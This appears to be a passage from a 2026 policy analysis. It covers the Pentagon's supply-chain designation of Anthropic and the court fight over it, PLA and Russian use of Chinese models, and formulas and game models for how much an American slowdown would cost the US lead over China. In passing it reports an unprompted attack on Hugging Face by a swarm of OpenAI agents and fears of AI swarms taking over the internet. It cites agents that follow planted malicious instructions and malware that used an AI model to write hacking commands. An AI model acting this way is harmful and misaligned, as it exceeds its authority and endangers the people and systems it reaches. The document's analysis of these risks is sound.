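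Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The following day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a draft contract.

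### Each side's reasons

Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law might not protect Americans. It also said that giving up its limits on these uses would betray the company's founding purpose.

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have blocked little that the armed forces wanted to do at the time. The argument was largely about who should decide on future uses.

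The government answered that elected leaders and their officials should decide. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned how Claude was used in an operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

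That worry is reasonable, because a commander can't stop to negotiate a software licence during an attack. But it is mainly an argument for buying from another supplier. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and its lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The worry also doesn't justify stopping contractors from using Claude in non-military work.

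### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The first law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic fitted that description. The government had offered only a four-page memorandum as justification and had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

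The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the second law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

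The judges also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin found that the limits on military users were only contractual, and that Anthropic couldn't see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Katsas was concerned that Anthropic could enforce its terms through training. These views are partly compatible, because a model stays fixed while in service but Anthropic trains its replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use, though tests could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances.

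The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work. Judge Lin had already struck down the wider ban on contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision could expose every government contractor to a similar supply chain designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

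### What the armed forces lost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An order of 5 March gave its departments 180 days to finish, so they had to replace the software during a war.

The break was less complete than the announcements suggested. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos, according to April news reports cited in Lin's ruling. Government employees and contractors also kept using Claude after Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March, according to the National Review opinion article *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

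The court record identifies only one replacement, OpenAI, which announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors". The record doesn't show which of Claude's tasks OpenAI took over, or whether the results got worse.

The two companies' test scores give a rough idea of the possible loss. On the Terminal-Bench scores above, Claude Opus 4.6 had about 1.6 times GPT-5.2's odds of completing a task. By November, OpenAI's best model was only three points behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's general index. Rebuilding systems around a different model may have hurt the Pentagon more than any difference in quality.

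One company's refusal therefore does little to weaken a country's armed forces as long as a competitor with a similar model is willing to supply them. A joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would matter far more. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity. The government could respond to a joint refusal by invoking the Defense Production Act.

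Anthropic's restrictions ruled out two uses of Claude. The government responded by removing Claude from everything else as well, including intelligence work that Anthropic was willing to support. Most of the disruption came from that decision, though the Pentagon would say it couldn't rely on a supplier that reserved the right to refuse.

### What Chinese procurement records show

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its requests to suppliers. These requests are useful evidence of what its units want, but they don't show that anyone built the systems or that soldiers use them.

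Many requests name commercial models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information and analyse flight paths. Other requests were for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a network for practising attacks and defence) that worked with DeepSeek and other models.

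The House committees found similar records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. In October 2024 the PLA sought Z.ai's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that would support both DeepSeek and Qwen, and in May it wanted four Chinese model families to run on a network with no internet access. A notice dated 10 July was a request for a cyber range with DeepSeek. Its terms were almost identical to those of the Anhui request, so the two reports may describe the same project. The committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek.

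The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits could have concerned anything from a joint hacking project to a sales demonstration.

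Few known procurement requests name DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens over six months on a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. The most sensitive purchases presumably never appear there.

Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyses 2,857 awards for AI-related work made to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. But the awards cover every kind of AI, and the records end just before DeepSeek released R1. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the later contracts for tools built on DeepSeek.

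Evidence of actual use is more limited. Cheung and Lau mention pilot projects, and a senior engineer at the Shenyang institute that designs Chinese fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Reuters reviewed hundreds of patents, papers and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products had been built.

### What is known of Russian use

There is even less public evidence about Russia's armed forces. Remler lists Russian hackers among those who could benefit from open-weight Chinese models, and at least one group appears to have used one already. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program called LameHug that used an Alibaba Qwen model to write commands for searching infected computers. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute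 to Russian military intelligence.

The Qwen model had only 32 billion parameters and was about eight months old, so the hackers didn't need a model near the frontier. They could also have written such commands by hand. The case shows that Russia can use Chinese models for military hacking, but it isn't evidence that Russian commanders use them to plan operations.

| Evidence | What it establishes |
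|---|---|
| PLA request for DeepSeek to help command unmanned vehicles | a unit wanted the system |
| Patents from Beihang University for drone defence using DeepSeek | researchers proposed a method |
| 2,857 PLA contract awards | the PLA ordered AI products, not necessarily language models |
| DeepSeek at the Shenyang institute | use in weapons research, by an engineer's own account |
| LameHug | use in hacking, probably by Russian military intelligence |
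| Claude in Iran | use in combat, according to press reports |

### Whether authoritarian forces adopt models faster

China has some advantages in military adoption. Its companies can't refuse military work on principle, and the CSET report *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA favours quick prototypes and short purchasing schedules. CSET wants the United States to speed up its own military purchasing in response.

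Not all Chinese officers and engineers trust the models. Cheung and Lau cite defence researchers who found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations reported inconsistent response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Some of the research is unreliable. Experts at a PLA academy reportedly recommended V3 for small platforms because it is more compact than R1, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size. The experts may have confused V3 with one of the smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

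Chinese units would also inherit the models' security weaknesses. Remler cites a CAISI finding that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He presents this as a danger to American users, but an enemy could also plant such instructions in documents that a Chinese intelligence system reads. According to Recorded Future (2025), the PLA is probably already worried about a similar deception, foreign agencies using AI to produce convincing false material for its analysts.

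Political control could slow adoption too. The Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power, and political commissars share authority with the PLA's military commanders. Leaders who hesitate to let officers act alone may hesitate even more to rely on software whose reasoning they can't inspect. But they might also welcome AI as a way to watch their officers more closely. Little public evidence shows which effect is stronger, although some of the PLA researchers cited by Cheung and Lau want humans to keep authority over the models' decisions.

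The chip shortage probably limits wide deployment more than small experiments. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for just 16 Nvidia H100s to run fairly small DeepSeek and Qwen models. Export controls are unlikely to stop an order of that size, given the scale of smuggling. Running large models on isolated networks takes more chips, because each network needs its own hardware. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would need at least 12 of Huawei's 950DT chips just to hold its weights in memory.

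Export controls can also affect the PLA indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models it uses. McFaul and Bresnick make this argument, though they say that no one can tell from public records how many American chips the PLA uses. The effect would be smallest on tasks that last year's model already does well enough.

American forces face many of the same technical problems, including old software that is hard to connect to new models, but they had Claude on classified networks and reportedly used it in combat while Anthropic's restrictions were in force. There is no public evidence of comparable Chinese use. Because China keeps its military systems secret, this is weak evidence of an American lead in adoption, but it is evidence against the idea that ethical limits have already left American forces behind. The restriction on autonomous weapons would be a greater disadvantage if models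 became reliable enough to control them, since Anthropic currently objects partly because models are not reliable enough.

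## How long the lead could last and how much slowing it would allow

If American developers slowed down, the time China needed to catch up would depend on the size of the American lead and on how much Chinese developers slowed down too. The two factors matter equally, though people who argue about a slowdown usually discuss only the lead.

### A calculation with adjustable assumptions

Let the lead be L months of progress, measured at today's pace. Let f be the leader's future pace and g the follower's, each as a share of today's pace, so f = 0.5 means that the leader progresses half as fast as now. After t months the gap is

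L + (f − g) × t.

A follower that is L months behind catches up after L ÷ (g − f) months, where g is the follower's pace and f is the leader's, both as fractions of full pace. If g is not larger than f, the follower never catches up. If the leader is seven months ahead and slows to half pace while the follower stays at full pace, the follower catches up in 7 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 14 months. If the follower depends on copying and slows to 0.75, catching up takes 28 months.

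| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 1 | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 months | 28 months | 36 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 16 months | 28 months | 36 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | never | never |

The smallest gap on Epoch AI's index is four months, and the average is seven. ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased models, which would bring the average to nine.

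Supporters of a slowdown mainly want dangerous capabilities to arrive later. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed. If the leader progresses at f times its normal pace for T months, while its follower progresses at g times that same pace, the leader reaches a given capability level (1 − f) × T months later and loses (g − f) × T months of its lead.

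If the follower keeps its full pace, a year's delay uses up a year of lead. If the leader slows to half its full pace and the follower to three-quarters, a year's delay uses up only six months. A seven-month lead therefore allows a delay of seven months in the first case and 14 in the second. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The 14-month delay would be long enough for one extra year but not two.

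The formula holds both paces constant, but copying becomes less useful as a follower gets closer, so a Chinese developer would probably slow down before drawing level. It also treats all skills alike, though the lead in hacking could disappear before the general lead does. Finally, it leaves out what the leader can do while training more slowly, such as building data centres, which could let it speed up again with more chips than it had before.

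### Whether Chinese developers would slow down too

ChinaTalk estimates that China, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. The estimate builds on figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, which distillation shortens by about six and a half months.

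According to ChinaTalk, followers also gain a little in other ways. For example, they can buy specialised training data a few months after American firms do, at a fraction of the price.

These numbers are rough. OpenAI's compute has recently grown fourfold a year, so a sixteenfold gap could also be counted as 24 months. An estimate of where China would stand without American help doesn't show how fast it would progress if that help ended. It suggests that g would be below 1, but not how far below.

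In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, American developers limit their inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in their own research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead but not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before. On IFP's figures, sixteen times as much compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so one doubling is worth a little over three. Giving up half their compute would therefore shorten American developers' lead of six or seven months by about three months. Giving up three-quarters would eliminate nearly all of the lead, unless Chinese developers also lost ground from having less to copy.

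In the other kind of slowdown, American developers keep building but hold finished models back longer for testing. If they all waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose six months of new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even grow. But capabilities inside the American companies would keep rising at the same speed, so the delay would do little to reduce risks that arise before release.

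Both results depend on Chinese developers still getting a lot of help from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences last, Chinese developers have already lost much of the help that a slowdown would take away. They should then fall behind if American developers keep their current pace, but an American slowdown would do less to slow them.

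The defences may not last, because customers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes software. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. If the leader moved at half pace, about 0.75 would be a reasonable but uncertain guess for the follower's pace.

### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

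Under the plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democracies would then agree on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei says companies would keep training models throughout.

Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slow down more, he writes in a passage quoted by Qian, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". His limit is correct if Chinese developers keep their pace, but if they slow down too, democracies can slow down by more than their current lead without falling behind.

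Qian objects that no lead will ever feel large enough. On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that America should get further ahead before slowing down, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down. This is a fair criticism of anyone who won't name a figure, but the calculation above gives one once someone chooses a delay and estimates the follower's pace.

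Others think the present lead already leaves room for more slowing than Amodei thinks it does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would put the American lead higher, particularly because China would struggle to push the frontier forward after reaching it. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

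President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that winning would itself help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He later called the fears "a hoax" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). His former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect the early leaders from newer rivals, and said that worried companies could slow down without anyone's permission.

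The administration wasn't united. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, called Amodei's proposals "actually pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. The voluntary accord of 29 September followed. Trump described it as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models.

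Sacks's point about permission has some force, since each company controls its own pace. But f depends on the fastest American firm. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that if one major developer refused to join, the world would face almost as much risk as before. The companies would therefore have to agree to slow down together, and competition law makes that awkward. Amodei wants the government to legally permit such agreements. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call to slow down but said that work on safety needn't wait for an antitrust exemption. Leicht warns that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

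In November Amodei instead proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei still opposes a complete pause. The Future of Life Institute goes further. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work, until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until then.

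### Beijing's answer and the problem of checking

China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to Amodei's essay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both were reacting partly to the essay's demands for tighter limits on chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's access to advanced computing power.

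Amodei hasn't really answered Lee's question, although Anthropic has argued that America will get better terms from a position of strength. Singer expects Beijing to soften its stance if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. There are already small signs of interest. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a faster start on a system for managing AI risks. The White House took steps during Xi Jinping's state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

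Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, followed by testing before release, a speed limit on self-improvement, and finally a full pause.

A speed limit on AI development would be very hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where other countries couldn't detect them. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators working inside the labs might see the difference, but it is hard to imagine either government letting the other's inspectors into its best laboratories, and without them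 each side would have to guess the other's pace.

### Slowing down as a game between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice as a game with superintelligence at stake. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the mathematics.

Each state either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by a racing state has a 15% chance of ending in a catastrophe that hurts both sides. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. If the other side is pausing, a state does better to pause as well when

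C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racing state's win is safe (0.85), and P is the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, which equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A wider gap lowers P for the leader and raises it for the follower, which makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing.

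The table gives the smallest value of C at which each state would pause. The values come from applying the formulas to the hardest case that Roussel and colleagues plot, in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

| State and situation | Evenly matched | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 1.6 | any cost |
| Leader, even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
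| Follower, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower, even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good (C = 2). If they are evenly matched, each will pause as long as it trusts the other to do so. If one is far ahead, it will pause whatever the follower does, but the follower will race, and the leader's chance of winning will drop from 88% to 62%. In this case, widening the lead, as Amodei recommends, would remove the follower's reason to join a pause.

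At C = 5 the effect reverses. Both states pause without needing to trust each other if the lead is wide, but they still need trust if they are evenly matched. So a wider lead could help or hurt an agreement, depending on how dangerous China's leaders think superintelligence is. This dependence on their beliefs is the best argument for sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing, and The New Indian Express complains that Amodei's essay gives such sharing only one sentence.

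Trump's remarks suggest values of W and C that lead to a race. If whoever wins AI wins everything, W is 1, and if the danger is a hoax, C is close to zero. Bauschard's doubts about what a lead is worth suggest a lower W, which makes a pause more likely. If the losing side kept 30% of the value of winning (W = 0.7), evenly matched states would agree to pause at a C as low as 0.8.

In the game, states decide once and can only pause or race, so it can't represent a leader that slows to half pace. Roussel and colleagues suspect that a middle option would make sense only in narrow circumstances, and that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but much of their evidence comes from polls and summits in 2023 and 2024. The American government's position has since moved the other way.

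### Forecasts of the gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI forecast that the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips will hold Chinese developers back. It was less certain about the longer term. In the terms used above, Epoch AI expects g to be at most slightly higher than f until about 2028 or 2029.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios without giving either a probability. In the first, America tightens chip controls and stops distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead growing. In the second, it doesn't, and China is close to parity. The scenarios are part of Anthropic's case for restricting its Chinese competitors.

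The better scenario requires a large change in the rate of Chinese progress. The lead is now seven months. If American developers keep their present pace, Chinese progress would have to fall to 80% of that pace for the lead to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, and to about a third for it to reach 24 months. A fall to 80% is believable if the new limits on rented chips work, but a fall to a third would mean that Chinese developers had lost most of their chips or most of what they copy.

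In Anthropic's worse scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind, which isn't far from the situation now. The introduction makes this sound more dramatic, describing China as "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America". The harm in the scenario comes mostly from China's wider use of its models at home and abroad.

Predictions that China will take the lead nearly always depend on a condition, such as an American slowdown or the end of export controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of Situational Awareness that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American companies greatly improved their security. He was predicting that China would reach parity through theft, rather than take the lead. When f and g are both 1, the formula gives no date for parity, so anyone who predicts one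 should say which of the two will change and why.

### What could change the result

AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap more than anything else, because the leaders have the most chips to run it on. If the pace of American progress doubled while China's stayed the same, the lead would grow by 12 months of progress every year.

Under a speed limit, the US would then give up much less than the table suggests. The lead would still grow even if the American pace were cut severely, from 2 to 1.25. Amodei similarly argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little.

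Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, including American models they rent, which Anthropic names as one way they might approach parity. Faster progress also makes a lag measured in months misleading. If both sides doubled their pace, a gap of seven months' progress would take only three and a half months to cross, so the lag would halve even though the difference between the models stayed the same.

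China makes so little high-bandwidth memory that its chip production probably won't raise g much before 2029. Changes in American policy could have a quicker effect. By the rule that a doubling of compute is worth about three months, controls that halved Chinese developers' compute would lengthen the lead by about three months, and H200 sales that doubled their compute would shorten it by the same amount. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten the controls.

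The administration has been reluctant to go much further because China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which America needs for precision-guided missiles and drones, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Kyle Chan of Brookings adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A Chinese embargo could therefore lower f while the controls lowered g.

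A theft of weights would immediately eliminate the lead, at least in the best existing model. The thief would still have fewer chips to run the model on and have to build the next one alone, so the gap should reopen if f stays above g. The slower the leaders move, the longer a stolen model stays near the frontier. A slowdown without better security would therefore make theft more rewarding, so companies that slow down could sensibly move some of the freed staff to security.

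Leading firms could also keep their best models for internal use or limit them to a few trusted customers. They would lose revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese firms. As with longer testing, the true gap would probably hold or widen, but published rankings would show it narrowing for a while, because Chinese firms would keep releasing models while the American entries grew older.
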